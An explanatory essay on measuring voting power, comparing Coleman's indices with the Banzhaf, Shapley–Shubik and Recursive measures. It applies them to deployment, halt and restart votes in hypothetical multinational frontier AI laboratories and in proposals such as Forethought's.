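# Measuring the power to block and the power to initiate in a jointly governed AI laboratory

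## The votes a joint AI laboratory would take

A joint AI laboratory is an organisation in which several states fund and govern one project to build frontier AI, the most capable models that anyone can make at a given time. Most proposals use weighted voting, in which members that invest more have more votes, as in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members would vote on many matters, including budgets and staff, but two kinds of vote bear most directly on safety. In a deployment vote, members decide whether to release or use a model, and in a halt vote, they decide whether to stop training or operation.

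A member's share of the votes is a poor measure of its influence on either decision. A state with a quarter of the votes may gain or lose a veto when the voting rule changes by a single vote. Social scientists have devised indices of voting power to measure influence directly. In 1971 the American sociologist James Coleman proposed a pair of indices that measure the power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it. This distinction matters for a laboratory whose rules make it easy to halt work and hard to deploy a system.

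The argument for that asymmetry is that a needless halt delays work but the members can lift it later, while a harmful deployment may be impossible to undo. Forethought gives related reasons in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that proposes a US-led project with votes in proportion to equity. Forethought values the ability to pause, even for a few months, while AI is advancing very fast. It also wants real limits on American power over the most important decisions, and would give the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. The note does not propose a low vote threshold for a halt.

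### Whether such a laboratory exists

As of early December 2026, no jointly governed AI laboratory appears to be operating, and none seems to have a charter with voting rules. The nearest candidate is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory.

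It is not yet clear how close EFAI will come to the frontier. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a joint lab for frontier models that should reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the fullest account of the launch, lists models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. It also says the future management will choose the first programmes.

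The seven states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the EU offers its members to speed up and simplify multi-country projects, according to the OECD policy database entry *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025). The consortium is to be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will recruit the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Neither entity exists yet, and operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. Under this design the states would vote, if at all, in the consortium, one level above the people who run the models.

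Neither Libnanews nor Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports a voting rule, and readers cannot infer the voting weights from the contributions. Private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years in money, computing time and engineering support. The states are considering contributing 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, but the launch document does not divide those hours among them. It also leaves open the licences under which the laboratory would publish its models and their parameters. Those licences are the closest the project comes to a deployment rule.

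If a voting rule is adopted, it will probably be in the consortium's statutes. The Digital Commons EDIC, an existing consortium, has an Assembly of Members that decides on winding up the organisation (EUR-Lex, *Essential elements of the statutes of DC-EDIC*). EFAI's consortium will presumably have a similar assembly.

Other recent initiatives are less like a joint laboratory. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July to establish an intergovernmental AI body, but does not describe it as a laboratory. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. An oversight body would check what developers build, and would take different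 votes from a body that builds models itself. For now, anyone measuring power in a joint laboratory has to work from proposals, invented examples and older institutions that use weighted voting.

### How weight and power come apart

One of those older institutions, the European Economic Community (EEC), is both the source of the vocabulary and a cautionary example. The EEC, the forerunner of the European Union, had six members from 1958 until the end of 1972. In its Council of Ministers, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, for a total of 17.

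A member's weight is the number of votes it casts, always as one block: France could not cast three votes for a motion and one against. The threshold is the weight in favour that a motion needs in order to pass, and in the Council it was 12. (The technical literature calls this number the quota.)

A winning coalition is a group of members with enough votes to pass a motion. France, West Germany and Italy formed one in the Council, with exactly the 12 votes required. A blocking coalition is a group whose refusal is enough to make the motion fail. Blocking took six votes, because the remaining 11 fell short of the threshold. France and Belgium could therefore block a motion together, but Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had only five votes between them, so the three large states could still pass it.

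The remaining basic term is the swing, a division of the other members in which one member's vote decides whether the motion passes. Suppose France, West Germany and the Netherlands are in favour, with 10 votes between them, and Italy and Luxembourg are against. This division is a swing for Belgium, because the motion passes with 12 votes if Belgium votes yes and fails if it votes no.

Luxembourg had no swings. Its single vote could decide a motion only if the other five members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, one short of the 12 needed. Their weights were 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, so their votes always added up to an even number. Luxembourg held almost 6 percent of the votes and half the weight of Belgium, but it could not affect the outcome of these decisions. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, cites the case as a well-known example of a member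 with votes and no power. Such a member is called powerless or, in the technical literature, a dummy.

Luxembourg was powerless because of the voting rule, and it stopped being powerless when the rule changed. Twelve votes were enough on their own only where the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission. In other qualified-majority decisions, the 12 votes also had to come from at least four members, so Luxembourg could be the fourth state that the three large ones needed. Where the treaty required unanimity, Luxembourg could block any decision. When Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973, Luxembourg received two of the 58 votes, and the threshold became 41. Its share of the votes fell from about 6 percent to about 3.4 percent, but it could now turn a losing coalition into a winning one, because the four largest members together had 40 votes,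 one short of the threshold.

The other extreme is a veto, which a member has when it forms a blocking coalition by itself. The United States has one in the IMF, where the most important decisions require 85 percent of the votes. In 1999, the year Leech analyses, the United States had just over 17 percent, so the other members could not reach 85 percent without it. The IMF raised this threshold from 80 percent in 1969 so that the United States could reduce its financial contribution and keep its veto.

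A voting rule that gives a member a veto can also make it harder for that member to pass its own proposals. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, made this point in 1943 against an American plan to require a four-fifths majority for major decisions. The United States would have held 33 percent of the votes, enough to block any such proposal. Keynes replied that the same rule would let groups of smaller countries block American proposals, and that it would reduce the United States' power to obtain changes as much as it increased its power to prevent them.

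IMF members rarely vote and look for consensus instead. Leech argues that the formal voting rules still shape their bargaining, because every member knows who would win a vote. The same seems true of a joint laboratory, since a state that knows it cannot stop a deployment has less to trade in the talks beforehand.

### A laboratory with five members

A hypothetical laboratory with five member states shows how these powers differ and is small enough to check by hand. Each member's votes are proportional to its investment. Of the 100 votes, A has 40, B has 25, C has 15, D has 12 and E has 8. A deployment needs at least 75 votes in favour, and a halt needs at least 30. Every member votes yes or no.

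If a motion to deploy a model fails, the model stays unreleased, but if a motion to halt work fails, the work continues. Anyone who blocks a halt therefore keeps a training run or a system going against the wishes of those who want it stopped.

The halt threshold is also unusual because it is below half. In the Council and the IMF, a motion always needed at least a majority of the votes cast. In this laboratory, A can stop the work with its own 40 votes even if the other four members, with 60, all object.

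A member, alone or with others, may then be able to start a deployment, block a deployment, start a halt, or block a halt. Starting means turning a motion that would have failed into one that passes, and blocking means turning a motion that would have passed into one that fails.

| Power | Votes it takes | Members that can do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start a deployment | 75 in favour | None |
| Block a deployment | 26 against | A |
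| Start a halt | 30 in favour | A |
| Block a halt | 71 against | None |

Blocking a deployment takes 26 votes, because if members with only 25 refuse, the other 75 are just enough to pass it. Blocking a halt takes 71 votes, because if members with only 70 refuse, the other 30 are just enough to pass it.

A is the only member that can act alone, and it can do so only to veto a deployment or order a halt. To get a model deployed, it needs another 35 votes, either from B with C or D, or from C, D and E together. To keep the work running when others want a halt, it needs another 31 votes, either from B with any one of C, D and E, or from C, D and E together.

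B has 25 of the 100 votes, one short of a veto on deployment. If B alone refuses, the other four have exactly the 75 votes needed to deploy the model. B cannot order a halt alone either, but it can with any one of the others, even E, whose 8 votes bring the total to 33.

A single figure for "blocking power" would be misleading. For example, C and D together have 27 votes, which is enough to block a model's release but three too few to stop a training run. If A and B want the run to continue, C and D can stop it only with E's support.

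E is the member closest to Luxembourg's position. It has one swing in the deployment vote, which occurs when A, C and D are in favour with 67 votes and B is against, so E's eight votes bring the total to exactly the 75 required. In every other division of the four larger members, the motion passes or fails whatever E does. If the deployment threshold rises from 75 to 76 and the weights stay the same, A, C and D fall one vote short even with E's support, and E loses its only swing. E then still has 8 percent of the votes but no power in deployment votes. The same change gives B a veto over deployment.

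## Choosing an index that separates blocking from initiating

A count of swings, such as E's single swing in the deployment vote, means little until it is compared with the number of ways the vote can go. James Coleman compared it with the number of coalitions that win to get an index of blocking, and with the number that fail to win to get an index of initiating. He presented both, with a third index for the body as a whole, in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), a paper for the RAND Corporation. The published version followed in 1971.

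### Coleman's three indices

Suppose a body has n members and each votes yes or no. The members in favour can form 2^n different coalitions, counting the case where nobody is in favour. Let W be the number of winning coalitions, so that 2^n − W coalitions fail to win, and let s be the number of swings that one member has. Coleman's indices are then:

- power to act (of the whole body) = W / 2^n
- power to prevent action (of one member) = s / W
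- power to initiate action (of one member) = s / (2^n − W)

Both member indices have the same numerator, s, because each swing pairs one of the W winning coalitions with the losing coalition that results if the member votes no instead of yes.

For example, a laboratory might have three members, X with 45 votes, Y with 30 and Z with 25, and require 70 votes for a deployment. Three of the eight possible coalitions win: X with Y, X with Z, and all three together. The power to act is therefore 3/8. X has three swings, because its vote decides the outcome whenever Y, Z or both are in favour. Y has one swing, when X is in favour and Z is against, and Z has one, when X is in favour and Y is against.

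| Member | Weight | Swings | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Y | 30 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Z | 25 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

X has a power to prevent of 1 because no coalition can win without it. Its power to initiate is lower because adding its votes does not pass every failing motion. X can pass a motion that Y, Z or both support, but its 45 votes are not enough on their own. Any member with a veto has a power to prevent of 1, but only a dictator, whose vote settles every motion, has 1 on both indices.

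If every division is equally likely, the indices are also probabilities. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) explain in *Voting Power Measurement*, their history of the field, that the power to prevent is the chance that a member's vote is critical given that the motion passes, and the power to initiate is the chance that it is critical given that the motion fails. Das and Rezek (2018) write the indices the same way in *Voting Power: A Generalised Framework*, and suggest that Coleman was perhaps the first to appreciate that making a losing side win differs from making a winning side lose.

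Equal likelihood is the strong assumption that each member votes yes or no with equal probability and independently of the others. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, defends it as reflecting each member's right to vote either way. On this view the indices describe what the rules allow, which is why critics object that they ignore what members want. Coleman thought that analysing the rules could help predict behaviour but was not enough on its own.

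In Coleman's sense, to "initiate", like to "start" in the five-member laboratory, means to make a failing motion pass, not to propose one. In the EEC, the Council acted on proposals from the European Commission, which had no vote there and so no power to initiate. A joint laboratory would need a separate rule on who may call a halt vote. If only the director could call one, a state with a high index could not use its votes until the director called it.

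The power to act matters because a member can have a large part of the influence over a body that hardly ever acts. Coleman found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that its enlargement made matters worse. The counts agree. The original council had eleven members and needed seven votes in favour, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions won, or 2.8 percent. Today's council has fifteen members and needs nine votes, again including all five, so 848 of 32,768 coalitions win, or 2.6 percent. (Both figures treat an abstention as a vote against.)

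### The link to the Banzhaf measure

The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a member's vote is decisive if every other member is equally likely to vote yes or no. The other n − 1 members can vote in 2^(n−1) ways, and the member is decisive in s of them, so the measure is s / 2^(n−1). In the three-member laboratory it is 3/4 for X and 1/4 each for Y and Z.

Felsenthal and Machover trace the measure's history in detail. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed an equivalent measure in 1946, but other researchers forgot it. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented it in 1965 to criticise weighted voting in legislatures. Coleman then developed his own indices, apparently without knowing of Banzhaf's work.

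Leech shows that the Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two member indices. (To find the harmonic mean of two numbers, take the average of their reciprocals and then the reciprocal of the result.) The proof takes three lines:

- 1 / power to prevent = W / s
- 1 / power to initiate = (2^n − W) / s
- the average of the two = 2^n / 2s = 2^(n−1) / s, which is 1 / Banzhaf measure

For X, the reciprocals of 1 and 3/5 are 1 and 5/3. Their average is 4/3, and the reciprocal of that is 3/4, as before.

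The power to prevent and the power to initiate are equal for every member when exactly half of all coalitions win. W and 2^n − W are then both 2^(n−1), so both indices divide s by the same number as the Banzhaf measure does. Suppose the deployment threshold in the three-member laboratory falls from 70 to 51. Any two members can then pass a motion, so four of the eight coalitions win and each member has two swings. All three measures are 1/2 for every member.

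A simple majority rule has this property if ties are impossible, because every division then has a winning side. If ties are possible, neither side wins a tied division, so fewer than half of all coalitions win.

The distinction between blocking and initiating matters for thresholds above half of the votes and also for those below half, such as the 30 votes out of 100 that halt work in the five-member laboratory. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) is too narrow in stating that the distinction matters only above half. It uses Coleman's member indices only for the presidential election, where the threshold was 60 percent.

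### The Shapley–Shubik index and Coleman's objection

The main rival to the Banzhaf measure is the Shapley–Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, before Banzhaf published his version of the measure. If members declare their support for a motion one after another, the member that brings the total up to the threshold is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

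X, Y and Z can vote in six orders. X is pivotal in the four orders in which it comes second or third. When X comes first, the next member is pivotal, so Y and Z are each pivotal in one order. The indices are 2/3 for X and 1/6 each for Y and Z.

These differ from the Banzhaf shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which are the Banzhaf measures rescaled to add up to one, because some swings occur in more orders than others. X's swing when Y and Z are both in favour occurs in two orders, Y–Z–X and Z–Y–X, while its swing when only Y is in favour occurs in one. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley (1979) describe the two indices as comparable but not equivalent.

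Coleman objected to the Shapley-Shubik index's use of orders, which gives different weight to coalitions of different sizes. His own analysis counts each coalition once. His deeper objection was that the index treats a vote as a contest for a prize that the winners share. Shapley and Shubik adapted it from the Shapley value, which measures what each player in a bargaining game can expect to receive from a fixed total. In a passage that Felsenthal and Machover quote, Coleman wrote that the usual problem in a collective body is control over what the body does, not "a division of the spoils among the winners."

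He conceded that some votes involve spoils. At an American party convention, for example, the delegations that back the winning candidate may share the offices that come with victory. A joint laboratory would probably have votes of both kinds. A vote on how to divide computing time among the members would be fairly close to a contest for a prize. A decision to release a model is different because it also affects the members that voted against it, and the members in favour cannot divide its consequences among themselves.

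The idea of a prize also explains why many game theorists require a threshold above half. With a lower threshold, two opposing groups can both win, but they cannot both take the whole prize. In the five-member laboratory, A has enough votes to halt the work, and so do B and C together. This is not a problem for Coleman, because the result is the same whichever group orders the halt. Leech calls the requirement of a threshold above half "little more than a bad habit". Some real bodies use lower thresholds. *Voting Power*, a handbook chapter by Napel (2017), gives the example of parliamentary votes to set up a commission of inquiry.

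The Shapley–Shubik index can also be derived without assuming a prize. In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin derived it as the probability that a member is decisive when all members have the same chance of voting yes and that chance is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Felsenthal and Machover accept this as a measure of influence, but they object that it goes beyond the voting rules by assuming that members behave like clones.

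Mathematicians have also tried to settle which index to use by listing the properties a good index should have and proving that only one index has them all. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) consider this approach a failure so far in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*. Such proofs exist for both indices, but critics of each have found some of the required properties unmotivated or chosen to fit the index. If the critics are right, the choice must depend on what one wants to know about a vote.

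### Whether Coleman's indices add anything

Many writers treat Coleman's work as a restatement of Banzhaf's. In *A Comparison of Power Indices and a Nonsymmetric Generalization*, Shapley (1977) attributes a single measure to "Banzhaf and Coleman". Napel goes further, calling Coleman's separation of passing from failing motions one of two "inessential re-scalings" of the Banzhaf measure.

Algebra supports this view. Dividing each member's power to prevent by the total for all members gives that member's share of all the swings. Doing the same with the power to initiate or the Banzhaf measure gives the same figure, called the Banzhaf share.

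Leech replies that the indices coincide only after this rescaling, which removes the differences that Coleman wanted to measure. For example, X's power to prevent is 1, which means it has a veto, but rescaling reduces this to 0.6. Its power to initiate stays at 0.6, because the three members' figures for initiating already add up to one. Someone who saw only the rescaled shares could not tell that X can block a deployment alone but cannot start one alone.

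Shares can also move in the opposite direction to power. Felsenthal and Machover give the case of a four-member body that needs three votes to pass a proposal, in which three members have one vote each and the fourth has none. When the fourth member also receives a vote, the first member's Banzhaf share falls from 1/3 to 1/4, but its Banzhaf measure rises from 1/4 to 3/8. The rise comes from the first member's power to initiate, which increases from 1/7 to 3/11 on Coleman's index because the member has more possible partners. Its power to prevent falls from 1 to 3/5 because it loses its veto.

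Even without rescaling, the Banzhaf measure cannot separate blocking from initiating. Leech discusses two extreme rules that make this plain: unanimity and its opposite, Coleman's example of a fire alarm, which any one person can set off. For three members the figures are:

| Rule | Power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Banzhaf measure | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
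| All three must agree | 1/8 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Any one is enough | 7/8 | 1/7 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index each give the same score to a member that can stop everything but start almost nothing as to one that can start everything but stop almost nothing. This is because the two members' voting rules are duals, meaning that the winning coalitions of one rule are the blocking coalitions of the other. *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) notes that each index always takes the same values under a rule and its dual.

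The critics are nevertheless right about any single vote. Divide a member's power to prevent by its power to initiate, and its swings cancel:

(s / W) ÷ (s / (2^n − W)) = (2^n − W) / W

The ratio of a member's power to block to its power to initiate depends only on how many coalitions win, so it is the same for every member that has any swings. In the three-member laboratory it is 5/3. X scores 1 for blocking and 3/5 for initiating, while Y and Z each score 1/3 and 1/5. X has three times Y's power in both respects, so the table does not show that a threshold of 70 favours X more as a blocker than as an initiator.

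Within one vote, Coleman therefore adds a single number to the Banzhaf measures, the whole body's power to act. A member's Banzhaf measure and this number are enough to calculate both of the member's Coleman indices. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the power to act cannot be calculated from the Banzhaf measures alone, even if they are known for every member.

Detecting a shift in influence between large and small members requires comparing two votes. Suppose X, Y and Z keep their weights and adopt a halt threshold of 25 votes, which each of them can reach alone. As in the fire alarm example, all three then have a power to initiate of 1 and a power to prevent of 1/7. Y therefore equals X on both measures in the halt vote, though it has only a third of X's power on each in the deployment vote. Anyone who claims that a set of rules moves influence towards small members has to say which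 two votes they are comparing.

### Counting contributions as well as decisive votes

The constant ratio follows from counting only decisive votes. Arash Abizadeh and Adrian Vetta, a political scientist and a mathematician at McGill University, argue that this leaves out part of voting power. In their example, three members decide by simple majority and all vote yes. None of them is decisive, because the motion would still pass 2–1 if any one of them switched. Under indices based on decisive votes, none of them exercised any power, even though the motion passed because of their votes.

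Abizadeh and Vetta propose a Recursive Measure that gives partial credit in such cases. In each division, a member scores 1 if its vote is decisive and 0 if it is on the losing side. If it is on the winning side but not decisive, its score is the average of its scores in the divisions that result when one member of that side changes its vote and the outcome stays the same. For the 3–0 vote there are three such divisions, all 2–1, and each member is decisive in two of them, so its score is 2/3. In a larger body, this step may have to be repeated several times. The final measure is the member's average score over all 2^n divisions.

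This measure can be split into yes-side power, from the divisions in which the member votes yes, and no-side power, from those in which it votes no. Splitting the Banzhaf measure this way adds no information because the two halves are always equal. A member's yes vote is decisive in one division exactly when its no vote is decisive in the otherwise identical division. With partial credit, the halves can differ, because a member that helps a motion to pass without being decisive gets some credit, but gets none in the division where it votes no and the motion still passes.

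For the three-member laboratory with its deployment threshold of 70, the Recursive Measure works out as follows:

| Member | Yes-side power | No-side power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.375 | 0.458 | 0.833 |
| Y | 0.188 | 0.167 | 0.354 |
| Z | 0.188 | 0.167 | 0.354 |

X, which has the veto, is stronger when voting no, while Y and Z are stronger when voting yes. Much of the difference comes from the unanimous divisions. When all three members vote yes, Y is not decisive, but it would be if Z changed sides, so it scores 1/2. When all three vote no, Y scores 1/3 and X scores 2/3. The Recursive Measure can therefore distinguish large members from small ones within one vote, which Coleman's indices cannot do.

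Abizadeh and Vetta support the measure with a set of tests for members that have a veto. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, define a veto on each side. A yes-blocker belongs to every winning coalition, like X in the deployment vote. A no-blocker can pass a motion alone, like A in the five-member laboratory's halt vote, and so can prevent a "no" outcome. The paper sets out five postulates, two of which are stricter versions of others:

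- **Merging.** If members form a bloc, the bloc should have no more power than its members had separately. The weak version applies when they are all blockers on the same side, and the strong version when at least one member is a blocker.
- **Minimum power.** A yes-blocker in a winning coalition of k members should have at least 1/k of a dictator's power, with a matching rule for no-blockers. The weak version applies only when every member of the coalition is a blocker.
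- **Added blocker.** A new yes-blocker that leaves the rules otherwise unchanged should not alter the ratio of the existing members' yes-side powers, and a new no-blocker should not alter the ratio of their no-side powers.

When three members must agree unanimously, the Banzhaf measure fails the tests on both merging and minimum power. Each member has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4, below the required 1/3. If the three merge, the bloc has a measure of 1, more than their combined 3/4 before merging. The Recursive Measure gives each member 5/12, which satisfies both requirements.

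The Shapley–Shubik index passes both minimum-power tests and the weak merging test, but it fails the strong merging test and the added-blocker test. In the three-member laboratory, X's Shapley–Shubik index is four times Y's. If a fourth member joins with a veto over every deployment and the rule otherwise stays the same, X's index becomes five times Y's, while X's Banzhaf measure remains three times Y's. Abizadeh and Vetta prove that the Recursive Measure passes all five tests.

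That result is weaker support than it looks, because they chose or adapted the postulates themselves. The added-blocker test originally compared members' total power, and they changed it to compare power on the yes side and the no side separately. Their reason was that a new veto may do more harm to members whose power lies mainly on the yes side, but the change also suits a measure that treats the two sides differently.

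They did not test Coleman's indices. Under unanimity, the power to prevent would be 1, well above the required minimum of 1/3, and the power to initiate would be 1/7, below the minimum. This does not seem to be a defect, because a member of a body that requires unanimity can do very little to get a motion passed. The postulates are designed for a single measure of all of a member's power, which Coleman wanted to avoid.

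Coleman's indices seem the better choice for designing a laboratory's voting rules. The Recursive Measure gives a state credit for supporting a deployment that would have gone ahead without its vote, which may help in judging who shares responsibility for the decision. But a state that wants to know whether it could have stopped the deployment needs a count of the cases in which its own vote was decisive.

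## Writing the deployment rule and the halt rule as two votes

Counting decisive votes requires an exact rule for each vote, and a charter may describe its decisions more loosely than that. To measure a decision, one has to establish what the motion is, what happens if it fails, who votes, and what total the motion needs. For the five-member laboratory the answers are:

| | Deployment vote | Halt vote | Restart vote |
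|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Release or use the model | Stop training or operation | Resume work after a halt |
| If it fails | The model stays unreleased | The work continues | The work stays stopped |
| Who votes | All five members | All five members | All five members |
| Votes needed, out of 100 | 75 | 30 | Not yet set |

Restarting needs its own vote because a failed restart motion leaves the work stopped. Drafters who set only a halt threshold do not specify who can end a halt.

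### From charter text to votes

Forethought's proposal for a US-led project may leave drafters to settle which voting rule applies to a halt. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). Forethought counts deployment decisions as major, along with releases of model weights (the model's parameters) and the targets for aligning the models, but it does not list halting. If a halt is an ordinary decision, it needs only a simple majority, and the United States could order or refuse one alone with its 52 percent of the votes. But if withdrawing a released model counts as a "deployment decision", it needs the same two-thirds majorities as releasing the model.

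The rule for using the kill switches in the data centres is also a voting rule. If each founding member can use them alone, one vote is enough to stop the work, but if the founders must act together, all nine have to agree. Forethought wants the switches to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres, so requiring American consent would defeat their purpose.

The total also depends on who votes. In Forethought's plan, non-founding members, including companies and individuals, can buy 23 percent of the equity, but only countries can vote. If companies and individuals bought all 23 percent, countries would hold the other 77 percent, and the American 52 percent would be 67.5 percent of the voting equity, slightly more than two thirds. The United States could then meet the two-thirds condition on votes by itself, though it would still need five other founders.

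*Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) points out that the effect of a voting threshold depends on what it is a fraction of. When the US Senate considered the Twelfth Amendment, 22 of its 34 members voted in favour, 10 voted against, and the record shows no vote for the other two. The 22 were more than two thirds of those who voted but less than two thirds of the Senate. Vermeule calls a rule absolute if it counts all the members, so that an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Both of the five-member laboratory's thresholds are absolute because they are out of all 100 votes. Vermeule considers absolute rules with a fraction below half possible but rare.

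The wording of the motion determines what happens by default. A charter could let a training run continue until 30 votes stop it, or it could require 71 votes to renew the run at regular intervals. If everyone votes, the two rules give the same result, because a renewal fails exactly when at least 30 votes oppose it. But if A is absent and the other four members want to continue, the run continues under the halt rule and ends under the renewal rule, because the four have only 60 votes.

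### Thresholds below half

Textbooks often exclude thresholds as low as the 30 votes for a halt. LibreTexts' *Weighted Voting* gives the example of three members with three, two and one votes and a threshold of three. If the largest member votes yes and the others vote no, the motion passes, because only votes in favour count towards a threshold. *Weighted Voting* instead concludes that there is no decision, because both sides have three votes.

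Macmillan's *How Weighted Voting Works* raises a better objection. A faculty adviser with two votes and two students with one vote each choose a film to show. With a threshold of two, the adviser can approve one film and the students another for the same screening. These motions conflict because nobody can carry out both. Two groups that each order a halt do not conflict in this way, but a halt can conflict with a deployment of the same model, depending on both thresholds.

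Many institutions already let a minority act. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) lists American examples: one fifth of the legislators present in either house of Congress can force a roll-call vote, four Supreme Court justices can take up a case, and in some places a set minority of the electorate can force a recall election. Most of its examples put a question before a larger body or make information public. A halt goes further because it changes what the laboratory does. The examples show that such rules can work, but they are weak evidence that states would let a minority halt the laboratory.

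The lowest possible threshold is that of Coleman's fire alarm. With n members, the only coalition that fails is the one with nobody in it, so 2^n − 1 coalitions win. Each member has one swing, which occurs when nobody else is in favour. Its indices, as Leech works them out, are:

- power to initiate action = 1 / 1 = 1
- power to prevent action = 1 / (2^n − 1)

With a halt threshold of 8 votes, which is E's weight, any member of the five-member laboratory could trigger a halt alone. Each member's power to prevent a halt would be 1/31, or about 3 percent. For nine founders who could each use the kill switches alone, it would be 1/511, or about 0.2 percent.

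The drawback of such a rule is false alarms, which Coleman himself cited as a nuisance that is hard to restrain. In another of his examples, which Leech retells, any one of a group of farmers beside a stream can decide to pollute it, while cleaning it up together would probably need a majority. The indices are the same for pollution as for the fire alarm. A threshold below half is therefore coherent for any action, but it is sensible only if acting wrongly does less harm than wrongly failing to act. That is the argument for making halts easy, whereas letting any member release a model alone would be more like letting any farmer pollute the stream.

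### When halting is the same as blocking

A halt vote can match a deployment vote so closely that the same groups control both. Suppose a deployment needs d of the 100 votes and a halt needs 101 − d. The coalitions that can halt are then exactly those that can block a deployment. For a coalition with v votes, the proof is:

- The coalition can block a deployment if the other members, who have 100 − v votes, have fewer than d.
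- This is the case when v is more than 100 − d.
- Votes are whole numbers, so v is then at least 101 − d, which is the halt threshold.

Each step also works in reverse, so the halt vote is the dual of the deployment vote. As *The topology of simple games* (2025) notes, the dual of the dual is the original vote, so the coalitions that can block a halt are exactly those that can deploy. If weights can be fractions, the halt threshold has to be just over 100 − d.

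Each member also has the same number of swings in both votes. Suppose member M's vote decides a deployment, with group F in favour and group G against. F can deploy with M but not without it. Since F and M can deploy together, G cannot block a deployment alone, so it cannot halt alone. Since F cannot deploy alone, G and M can block a deployment together, so they can halt. M's vote therefore also decides the halt vote when G is in favour of the halt and F is against. The same argument works from the halt vote to the deployment vote, so the swings pair off one to one.

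Let s be the number of M's swings and W the number of coalitions that can deploy. A coalition can halt exactly when the remaining members cannot deploy, so 2^n − W coalitions can halt and W cannot. Coleman's indices for the halt vote are then:

- power to prevent a halt = s / (2^n − W) = power to initiate a deployment
- power to initiate a halt = s / W = power to prevent a deployment

In the three-member laboratory, X has 45 votes, Y has 30 and Z has 25. The deployment threshold is 70, so the dual halt threshold is 31. X can halt alone, and Y and Z can halt together.

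| Member | Swings in each vote | Prevent deployment | Initiate deployment | Prevent halt | Initiate halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Z | 1 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The Banzhaf measure is the same in both votes because it depends only on the number of swings and the number of members. The Shapley–Shubik index is also the same, which can be shown by reversing the order of voting. If M is pivotal for a deployment, the members before M can deploy with it but not without it. In the reversed order, the members that came after M vote first. They can halt with M but not without it, so M is pivotal for the halt. Every order has exactly one reverse, so M is pivotal equally often in both votes.

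*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) turns this equality into a requirement called self-duality: an index should give a member the same power in a vote and in its dual. Coleman's member indices violate this requirement by design. An older proof that singles out the Shapley–Shubik index relies on a condition called transfer, which requires that adding the same winning coalitions to two different votes change each member's power by the same amount in both. With self-duality, Abe needs transfer only for votes in which nobody has a veto, because every other vote is either the dual of one of these or a dictatorship.

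Duality also weakens the case for excluding thresholds below half. *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games* (2009) cites Shapley's result that if two opposing groups can never both win under a rule, at least one of them always wins under its dual. The dual of a deployment vote at 75 is a vote at 26, in which both sides may have enough votes to win. The blocking coalitions of the 75-vote rule are the winning coalitions of this dual, so counting them already involves a threshold below half.

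The method also works for rules with two conditions, like Forethought's. Freixas and Kurz (2013), in *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power*, describe a similar rule for amending the Canadian constitution, which requires at least seven of the ten provinces that together have at least half of the population. No single set of weights with one threshold can reproduce that rule. Abe proves that if a rule requires two conditions together, its dual requires only one of the two dual conditions. A halt rule matching Forethought's deployment rule would therefore require either more than a third of the votes or any four of the nine founders.

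### The gap in the five-member laboratory

The five-member laboratory's deployment and halt votes are not quite duals. Deployment needs 75 votes, so the dual halt threshold would be 26, but a halt needs 30. A group with 26 to 29 votes can therefore block a deployment but cannot order a halt. C and D together, with 27 votes, are the only such group among the 32 possible coalitions.

C and D can therefore prevent a release by objecting beforehand. But if they agree to the release and later learn that the model is dangerous, A, B and E can keep it running against their wishes.

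This single coalition changes every member's number of swings in the halt vote. Compared with a threshold of 26, C and D each lose a swing, because the two of them can't order a halt on their own. A, B and E each gain one, because any of them can provide the votes that C and D lack.

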